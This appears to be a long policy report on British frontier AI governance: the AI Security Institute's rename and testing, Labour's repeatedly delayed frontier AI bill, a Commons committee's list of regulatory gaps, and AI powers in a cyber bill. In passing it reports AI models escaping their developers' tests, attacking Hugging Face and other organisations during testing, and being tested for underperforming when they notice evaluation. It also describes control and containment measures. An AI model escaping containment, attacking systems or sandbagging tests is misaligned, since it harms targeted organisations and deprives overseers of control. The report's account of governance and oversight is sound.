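The AI Security Institute shares its test findings with the developer first, in time for the developer to fix the problems. It also briefs the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, and shares some work with similar institutes in other countries. It publishes only some of its findings, withholding those that are commercially sensitive or related to security, and keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass its tests. The secrecy is sensible, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often the institute's findings have changed a model or delayed a release.

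If the institute finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, the company may still release the model. The institute does not guarantee that its findings are accurate, and it describes itself as a "secondary check" on the developer. It can warn ministers, who can press the company privately or publicly. AI minister Kanishka Narayan pressed developers publicly, in general terms, in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told them "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. In the same dispute, the European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model.

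Companies still have a reason to cooperate, because they get free testing by specialists, some of it based on secret knowledge they could not buy. The institute needs them to offer their next models for testing, which gives it a motive to keep disagreements private.

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary at the time, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The institute's American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name later that year.

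In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the statement that caused most of the controversy. Kyle tied the change to economic growth, arguing that people who trusted AI would be more willing to use it. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

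The institute gained one new team, on criminal misuse, which worked jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's first subjects included ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. By July 2025 it was recruiting for work on how criminals use AI, technical research, and possible interventions. The institute had not yet decided what those interventions would be, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

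On the same occasion, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. It came from the Sovereign AI unit, a different part of his department. Anthropic would also supply data on how people use its Claude models at work, to help the government plan for changes in employment. Meyer (2025) reported in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the deal was not exclusive and that neither side mentioned money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

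### Complaints from several directions

Critics mostly objected that the institute would no longer work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut it from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that neglecting the issue could turn the public against AI. If he is right, the change works against Kyle's aim of building confidence. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called it a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

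Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump, whose vice-president had just told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He also wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of AI escaping human control, and the press release did not list that danger among its examples. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the American group Center for AI Policy, similarly concluded that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator.

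The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different concern, about closer ties with defence. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear models for military use before they were ready, and wanted testing kept separate from partnerships with industry. The government had just combined the two. Kyle's department tested Anthropic's models and on the same day announced that it wanted to use them. Separate units handled testing and adoption, and nothing suggests that the agreement made any test less rigorous, but an unfavourable finding about Claude could now disrupt the department's own plans.

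People who thought the institute too gloomy also complained. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster use of AI, said she would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that taught the world how to put AI to work.

Kyle replied to the critics on 24 February. In a written statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he argued that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". He also told both Houses that danger might come "from the models themselves", and not only from people misusing them. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change met public expectations of such a body. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through a competition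 called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI products.

The reply was convincing on loss of control but weak on bias. Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The founding paper included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. The alternatives Kyle named do not replace this testing, because a competition for fairer AI products does not examine a frontier model before its release.

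### Whether the work changed

The institute's founding paper of November 2023 and the February 2024 description of its methods show what it planned and did under the old name. Its research agenda, which techUK (2025) described as newly published on 6 May 2025, shows its plans less than three months after the announcement in Munich.

| Subject | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | Security Institute, May 2025 |
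|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Main subject | Main subject, details withheld |
| Cyber attack | Main subject | Main subject |
| Fraud and other crime | Cyber crime only, with other misuse | Separate team |
| Safeguards | Main subject | Main subject, with more work on open models |
| Loss of control | Main subject | Main subject, plus programmes on control and alignment |
| Manipulation of people | Part of "societal impacts" | Separate area, "human influence" |
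| Effects on society | Democracy, trust, privacy | Over-reliance, jobs, essential infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | Planned area, one published study | Not among the areas |

The institute's work on loss of control grew, contrary to the prediction that it would forget about the subject. In the agenda, "control" means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, through monitoring and limits on what it can reach, and "alignment" means building systems that do not try to do harm. DSIT (2025) opened applications to a new fund on 5 March, less than three weeks after Munich. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* reported grants of up to £200,000, with control and alignment among the four priorities. The institute later set up another grant scheme, the Alignment Project, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes its aims.

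The institute did stop working on bias, and its published study gives an idea of the work it dropped. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school subjects and parents, and asked a language model, acting as a friend, to recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Staff also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models drew better pictures with much the same stereotypes.

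The institute may already have been winding down this work. In February 2024 it said its next studies of society would concentrate on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs, which is roughly what its human influence team now does. That team's work includes a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Chris Summerfield, who joined to lead the research on societal impacts, was still the institute's research director in mid-2026. The exclusion of free speech removed nothing, because the founding paper had not listed it as a subject.

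Kyle's claim that the work would not change is therefore mostly true. The institute lost one subject, gained criminal misuse and a new programme on society's resilience to AI, and kept the rest. The balance may have shifted further than the documents show, because they list the subjects but not how many people work on each.

The institute's list under its new name includes all four dangers named in the EU's Code of Practice, and neither list includes bias. British and EU officials largely agree on what to look for in a frontier model, but they disagree on whether developers should be required to let outsiders examine their models.

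### Testing in late 2026

In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) reported several weeks of work with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. A government with a legal right to test models would not have to negotiate to keep its access. The fear of losing access has since become an argument against legislation.

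Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was pre-release testing only in a limited sense, because some outside users already had the model. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) had reported on 1 October that Google was supplying Argon to trusted cyber defenders, without its usual restrictions on cyber work, and that ordinary customers would get it later. Narayan did not say when the institute's tests started, so the first outside users may have had the model before the tests finished, or even before they began.

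Developers increasingly release their most capable models this way, first to selected users and then to everyone. Tests during the first stage give the public some protection. But the early users have the model with its cyber restrictions off, and a test that finishes after they receive it cannot protect anyone if the developer chose the wrong users.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing, including for chemical and biological weapons, and whether the model notices tests and underperforms. Google must also give the AI Office a report on the model under the Code of Practice. Its cooperation with the British institute is voluntary, but the AI Act applies for as long as it sells the model in the EU.

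Ministers also asked the institute to help plan the government's response to serious incidents involving AI agents, together with the National Cyber Security Centre, which had worked with it for some time. On the same day as his statement, in the Imperial College London speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the institute a significant role in developing technical standards.

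On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a bleak assessment, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the next day. Burnham read from it when he appeared before a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. One reason was that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, which had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement "a lot closer in recent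 months".

The part about safety techniques restated a judgement from the agenda of May 2025, that nobody knew a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round their safeguards and causing harm. By November 2026, after a summer in which models had escaped from their developers' tests, the prime minister was repeating the warning to MPs. He had telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the directors signed their letter.

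## The frontier AI bill and its delays

The AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of developers because Labour has not passed the law it promised before the July 2024 general election. Keir Starmer's government announced a frontier AI bill after the election, delayed it several times, and left office two years later without publishing a draft. Andy Burnham's government, also Labour, now argues against the bill's central measure.

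### What Labour promised

Peter Kyle described the plan in February 2024, when he was Labour's technology spokesman in opposition. He wanted a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test results. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* cited this remark after the election because the new government had given no details of its own.

Labour's manifesto that June made a broader pledge. Its chapter *Kickstart economic growth* promised to make the development and use of AI models safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise appeared in a paragraph about a new office to help regulators approve products faster, so Labour's leaders evidently saw no conflict between regulating frontier developers and speeding up growth.

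The government kept the second promise in the same sentence, to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. In his speech at Imperial College London in October 2026, Narayan said he was proud to be the minister who had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, thirteen days after the election. Euronews (2024) reported that commentators had widely predicted a bill resembling the EU's AI Act. The government instead said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on developers of the most powerful models.

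Labour promised binding regulation in June 2024, but in July it promised only to look for a suitable law. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names the bills that will carry out most of its measures. It names more than 25, including a Football Governance Bill and a Tobacco and Vapes Bill, but none for AI. Bird & Bird's lawyers found nothing about the planned law's contents in the background notes either.

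A King's Speech shows which bills are ready or nearly ready, and the AI bill was not among them. Ministers do not have to introduce the bills it lists, and they can introduce others.

### The short bill

During 2024 ministers settled on a small bill. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, it was to focus on large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would mainly require companies to provide their models to the institute for testing.

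Kyle said at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024 that the voluntary agreements with developers were working and that he wanted to make them legally binding in the parliamentary session that had just begun. He also intended to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund without running it day to day, but this has not happened.

The bill would have been much narrower than the AI Act. It would not have covered recruitment tools or credit scoring, and there was no plan at this stage for rules on copyright. It would have gone further on testing, however, because a government laboratory would have routinely examined the most powerful models, whereas the AI Act leaves routine testing to the developers.

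Such a duty would have cost the cooperative developers little, since they were already lending their models to the institute. It would have mattered when a company refused, or when it offered a model too late for the tests to be useful. Ministers never published a text, so several basic points remain open:

- which models the bill would have covered
- how long before release a company would have had to hand a model over
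- what penalty it would have faced for refusing
- whether the institute could have stopped a release or only reported on the danger

If the institute could not have stopped a release, the law would have given it access to models but no control over companies that ignored its findings.

### Missed dates

On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle said "we remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". A year later, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quoted him to press the government on that commitment. A public consultation was supposed to come before the bill, which observers had expected by the end of 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Neither had appeared by then, and ministers gave no public reason.

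Members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, asked about the bill repeatedly in 2025. On 10 February, the first day of the Paris AI summit, a viscount complained that nobody could be confident about the bill's "scope, the timing and the intentions" and asked whether there was a plan. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, replied that the government was still committed to legislating and was "continuing to refine the proposals" (Hansard, 2025).

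Two weeks later the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer to stay in line with the new Trump administration. One source said a version of the bill had been ready for months, while another said there were still no firm proposals. The law firm Lewis Silkin gave the summer date with the qualifier "if at all". Onwurah, the science committee's chair, worried that the delay was meant to please Washington. In TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, she linked the delay to criticism by the US vice-president, JD Vance, and by Elon Musk.

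By late April the bill's subject seemed to be changing. Vallance told the Lords on 29 April that the government was still committed to a law and would keep it "proportionate" (Hansard, 2025). Reporting the same day in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, Hersey (2025) took him to mean that the law would cover artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), and would leave out anything that existing regulators already dealt with. Such a law would not have applied to any model then on sale, whereas the manifesto pledge had been about existing companies and the models they were already building.

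Kyle changed the plan again in June. He now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, and expected to introduce it in the next parliamentary session. Tech Monitor, citing another Guardian report, reported a delay of a year or more, because the session would open with a King's Speech that might not come before May 2026. On 21 July, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking when the government would publish its consultation (Hansard, 2025). Holmes had his own bill to create an AI regulator, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

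Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and PoliticsHome published an appeal urging her to finally deliver the bill. In November a minister told the Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Earlier that year, when asked about timing, ministers had said they were committed to a law.

### How copyright became part of the bill

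The copyright dispute began separately from the frontier AI bill. Under British law, people can copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence from the copyright owners. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which it favoured a rule like the EU's, which lets companies copy works unless the owners opt out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected that they would have to find and refuse every company that wanted to copy their work.

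In the spring of 2025 the Lords tried several times to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Commons, where Labour has a large majority, rejected the amendments each time. Parliament passed the bill in June without a disclosure rule, but required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

Kyle announced a wider AI bill days before that vote, probably in part to reassure the Lords that they would have another chance to settle the matter. But the announcement also tied the testing of dangerous models to a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries, although the two subjects have little in common. By May 2026 the government had dropped its preferred approach to copyright and had not chosen another, so a bill covering both subjects could not be ready.

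### What the government offered instead

The King opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) lists plans on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but calls an AI bill "conspicuously absent". Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* counts 37 bills in the programme and finds no plan for further AI regulation or for a settlement on copyright.

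The programme did include the Regulating for Growth Bill, which gives regulatory "sandboxes" a legal basis. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules so that a firm can test a new product for a limited time under supervision. A local council might, for instance, try software that assesses planning applications where the usual rules assume that an official does the work. The regulator can see how the product performs before anyone decides whether to change the rules permanently.

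Britain has used regulatory sandboxes since 2016, when the Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology that other countries copied. In October 2025 ministers proposed a similar sandbox for the whole economy, called the "AI Growth Lab". The UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* justified the proposal on the grounds that AI was the great economic opportunity of the coming decade and only 21% of British firms were using it. Ministers had not decided whether the government or the regulators should run the lab.

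Sandboxes, which relax rules for firms that use AI or build products with it, may well be useful to hospitals, councils and software companies, but they do nothing that the frontier AI bill was meant to do. Britain has almost no model safety rules to relax for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a trial of planning software would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station. The government could have pursued both policies, as the EU did in its AI Act, which provides for sandboxes alongside duties on developers.

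The idea of compulsory testing lasted a little longer inside the government. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on compulsory pre-release tests under Starmer had lapsed in his last months as prime minister. Jones had said in May that Starmer faced his "sternest political test", and a leader fighting for his job was unlikely to start a dispute with the largest technology companies.

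### The Burnham government

Burnham took over in July 2026, the month OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. By September, pressure for a law had grown much stronger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to "act responsibly", and AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation.

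Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before and referring Byrne to an article he had published in the Times. He wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His letter did not mention the manifesto pledge or a bill.

Narayan was blunter at Labour's annual conference soon afterwards. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his reasons were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there.

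John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. Licences on the scale that a frontier model needs are expensive and hard to obtain, and Buyers thought Narayan had this in mind. A company that trains without them risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime, and no public authority would stop the training.

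Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty at first claimed that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model, but dropped this claim at trial, accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures.

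The case shows that copyright gives little protection against a dangerous model. Most of the leading developers train their models abroad, outside the reach of British copyright law, and can then offer them in Britain. Even if Narayan had been right about training in Britain, his argument would have had no bearing on the promised bill, which was meant to let the institute test powerful models before the public could use them.

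Narayan conceded the point about borders in his speech at Imperial College on 12 October, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". He also said "we will legislate wherever necessary", a more open position than he had taken at the conference, but added that the government would not rely on law alone. To explain why, he said that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors.

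The story supports building up expert institutions such as the AI Security Institute, but it is a weaker argument for waiting to pass a law. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors and also gave them the right to enter mills and enforce the rules. The institute has far more technical skill than the four inspectors had, but it can examine a closed model only if the owner agrees.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for new legislation on frontier AI. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", but he put international agreement ahead of a British law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government's account of the day, lists four principles for other countries to adopt, including checks on developers by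 independent experts. It also announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The only bill it mentions is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The prime minister asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws". Burnham's third principle was very close to what Labour's short bill would have required of developers, and he could have put it to Parliament himself.

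Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham. He said the problem was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and thought that no single country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the best models. That same week the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal practice.

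Labour had proposed only that a handful of companies submit their models for testing. It had never claimed that one country's law would remove the risks, and Reynolds was right that it cannot. But Reynolds, a minister in a Labour government, was now calling that proposal counter-productive. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does so for its own market.

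### Why the bill never came

Journalists have most often blamed the bill's delays on American pressure. The evidence for this in 2025 is thin because it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Guardian. Lewis Silkin and TechRepublic both relied on that story, so their articles do not corroborate it. The explanation is still plausible. The Guardian's report appeared within two weeks of Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and the institute's change of name, and both decisions suited the new American administration. But Kyle promised the bill for that session on 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump's election, so the result did not immediately change the plan. No published document shows the American government asking Britain to drop the bill. Reynolds did express a concern about America on the record in December 2026, but it was about losing access to models, not about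 a demand from Washington.

The policy of putting growth first is much better documented. On 26 July 2024, the day he repeated his commitment to a law, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that AI offered opportunities the country "cannot afford to miss" (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). The Growth Lab proposal and the Regulating for Growth Bill followed from the same policy. These papers show that ministers put their effort into growth, but none gives growth as the reason for holding back the frontier bill, and Kyle said he wanted both.

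There is strong evidence that the copyright dispute delayed the bill, including a public consultation and the debates on the data bill. The dispute explains the delay after June 2025 well, since Kyle himself added copyright to the bill, but it cannot explain why the government missed its first target date at the end of 2024, when the bill had nothing to do with copyright. Ministers could also have separated the two subjects again and introduced the short bill on its own.

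Changes of minister explain less of the delay than they seem to. New ministers found it easier to drop a promise that someone else had made, but the bill was already late when they inherited it. Kyle held the post for the first fourteen months, during which the government missed its original date and postponed the bill twice. His successor had ten months before Burnham abolished the department. Narayan, the AI minister, stayed on when the prime minister changed. He had joined the department on 7 September 2025, according to the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, and a year later he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

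Uncertainty about what to regulate is the explanation for the delay best supported by the government's own statements, and it was there from the start. The King's Speech of 2024 announced a search for "appropriate" legislation, and Vallance was still refining the proposals in February and April 2025. Within a year, ministers moved from a bill on the language models already in use to one on systems that did not yet exist, and then to one that included copyright. But talk of refining proposals can also hide a decision to wait, and the anonymous sources of February 2025 disagreed about whether a finished version existed. The consultation would have forced ministers to settle the bill's scope in public. Holmes asked for it in July 2025, a year after the King's Speech, and the government has still not published it.

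## The powers Britain lacks and the one it is adding

On 18 November 2026, while ministers were arguing against a law on frontier AI, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists the powers Britain would need. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The government was already adding a power over AI developers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services such as water and electricity.

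The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry on 13 October, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded, and then the AI Security Institute and senior officials gave evidence.

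The committee wants Britain to use more AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. But it argues that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. Ministers had treated a frontier AI law as a possible threat to growth, but the MPs thought growth could suffer without one.

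### The ten gaps

| Gap | What the committee finds missing in Britain | Does EU law supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Official definitions of the harms and of how much risk is acceptable | Partly: the main risks are named, but companies set their own limits |
| Model access | A legal right to examine models | Yes |
| Independent verification | Outside checks on developers' safety claims | Partly: outside evaluators under the Code, and tests by the Commission |
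| Internal deployment and training | Controls on models before release, and containment that the state can enforce | Disputed, because the Act excludes research before release |
| Pre-release evidence | Proof of safety before a model goes on sale | Partly: a report from companies that signed the Code, but no approval |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
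| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt a model | Yes |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that cannot be recalled | Partly: the usual duties, with no extra step |
| Liability and redress | Adequate routes to compensation | Partly, through a separate law on defective products |
| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for staff who speak out | Yes |

The committee wants the government to define the harms it is trying to prevent and the level of risk it will accept. It argues that ministers who answer to Parliament should make these decisions, with advice from scientists. That arrangement would be stricter than the EU's, and hard to do well. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A usable limit would have to be based on something testers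 can measure, such as how much a model improves a beginner's chances of making a dangerous virus.

The MPs want the law to guarantee the access that the institute now gets by agreement. They treat evidence before release as a separate matter. A right of access helps the state look for dangers itself, but the state has limited time and may miss them. A duty to produce evidence before release makes the developer show that the model is safe enough, much as a drug company must for a new medicine.

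Someone also has to check whether the developer's evidence is true. On 30 November, for example, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham did not address the redactions, but suggested that the independent experts he wanted might work inside the laboratories. Narayan had said in October that the government would explore whether British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how AI systems are built and run. For instance, a chip that recorded how much computation it had done could help confirm the size of a training run.

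Britain lacks powers over internal deployment and training, which it would need to address failures like those of July, when models attacked other organisations during testing. Rules that apply only from release would not have covered an unreleased model. The committee wants controls on how companies train and use models internally, and "enforceable containment", which would let an authority require a company to keep a model confined. Enforcing such rules from London would be difficult because most leading developers do this work in the United States. Britain could make compliance a condition of selling models in the country, but it would still have to find out whether a company in California was complying.

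MPs had already raised incident reporting. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether he still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Five weeks later Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. The business committee wants incident reporting to be compulsory.

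It also wants the power to restrict or halt the use of a dangerous model. Some British regulators can already act against an AI service for other reasons. Ofcom, for example, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act, but that law deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children. It was not written for a model skilled at breaking into computer networks.

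An order to stop has little effect on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies. The committee says Chinese companies are producing more and more of these models, which it calls "difficult to control once released". It therefore wants stronger safeguards before an irreversible release.

Liability is another gap. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that it is hard to trace a harm to its cause and unclear who is legally responsible. The EU has revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026, but in 2025 it dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

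British law protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of a legal duty, or dangers to health and safety. An engineer who reports that a company has broken a voluntary promise to test a model may not be reporting a breach of any legal duty, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to receive the report. Extending the protection to such reports would cost little and would give the state information about work inside the laboratories that it cannot get any other way.

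The MPs think filling these gaps one by one would not be enough, so they also want a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation. A general duty would suit a fast-moving technology better than specific rules, because Parliament would not have to foresee each new danger. But developers would have to guess what a court might later decide they should have done. The MPs acknowledge that each approach has limits on its own, and ask the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

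### Why the institute is not the regulator

The committee wants a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar proposal in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator it proposed would be able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but said its work was disconnected from regulatory action.

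The main argument for two bodies is that companies tell the institute things they might hide from an authority that could fine them. Britain separates these roles in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why a plane crashed without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. An AI regulator could likewise use the institute's tests without making the institute's scientists act as inspectors.

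Staffing would be the main obstacle, because few people can test frontier models and the regulator would compete with the institute for them. The regulator might do better to employ lawyers and inspectors and commission technical work from the institute, although companies would then know that anything they showed the institute could end up with the regulator.

Governments usually reply to a select committee's report within two months, which would mean mid-January 2027. The committee cannot compel ministers to accept its recommendations.

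### A cyber law with European origins

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill amends 2018 cyber security regulations that Britain adopted to implement an EU directive while it was still a member. The EU has since replaced that directive with a stricter one. The bill also contains Britain's only planned legal power over frontier developers.

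The 2018 regulations cover organisations that provide essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some online services. These organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, an overview by the law firm Travers Smith, the bill extends direct regulation to data centres, managed service providers and "critical suppliers".

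A managed service provider looks after another organisation's computer systems. Under the tests in Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*, it must have a contract with that organisation, manage its IT on a continuing basis, and connect to its network. A company whose AI agent maintains a hospital's servers could meet all three tests, but one that only sells access to a chatbot would not.

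Regulators decide which companies are critical suppliers. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator may designate a company only if all these conditions hold:

- It supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation.
- It relies on computer systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential or regulated digital service.
- The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the country.

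Size is not one of the conditions. Narayan told MPs in February 2026 that size was only one indicator of risk and that the critical-supplier rules could cover smaller firms (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

These provisions were written mainly with outages and break-ins in mind. If hackers shut down a company that runs a hospital's appointment system, the hospital cannot book patients, and the regulator has a reason to examine the company's security. But an AI model can cause trouble even when its developer's systems are working properly. The peers Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions. This was a probing amendment, which members use to make a minister explain a bill. According to their explanation, published by the UK Parliament, they wanted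 to find out whether the bill's category of digital services included generative AI models and agents.

### The clause of 19 October

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber attacks and loss of control. Ministers tabled the amendment a week later. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The government also proposed limiting information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

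Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a fuller account of the powers in an article for the opinion site UnHerd. The government could

- inspect AI companies
- test their platforms
- require developers to test their own models
- impose sanctions on companies that refuse

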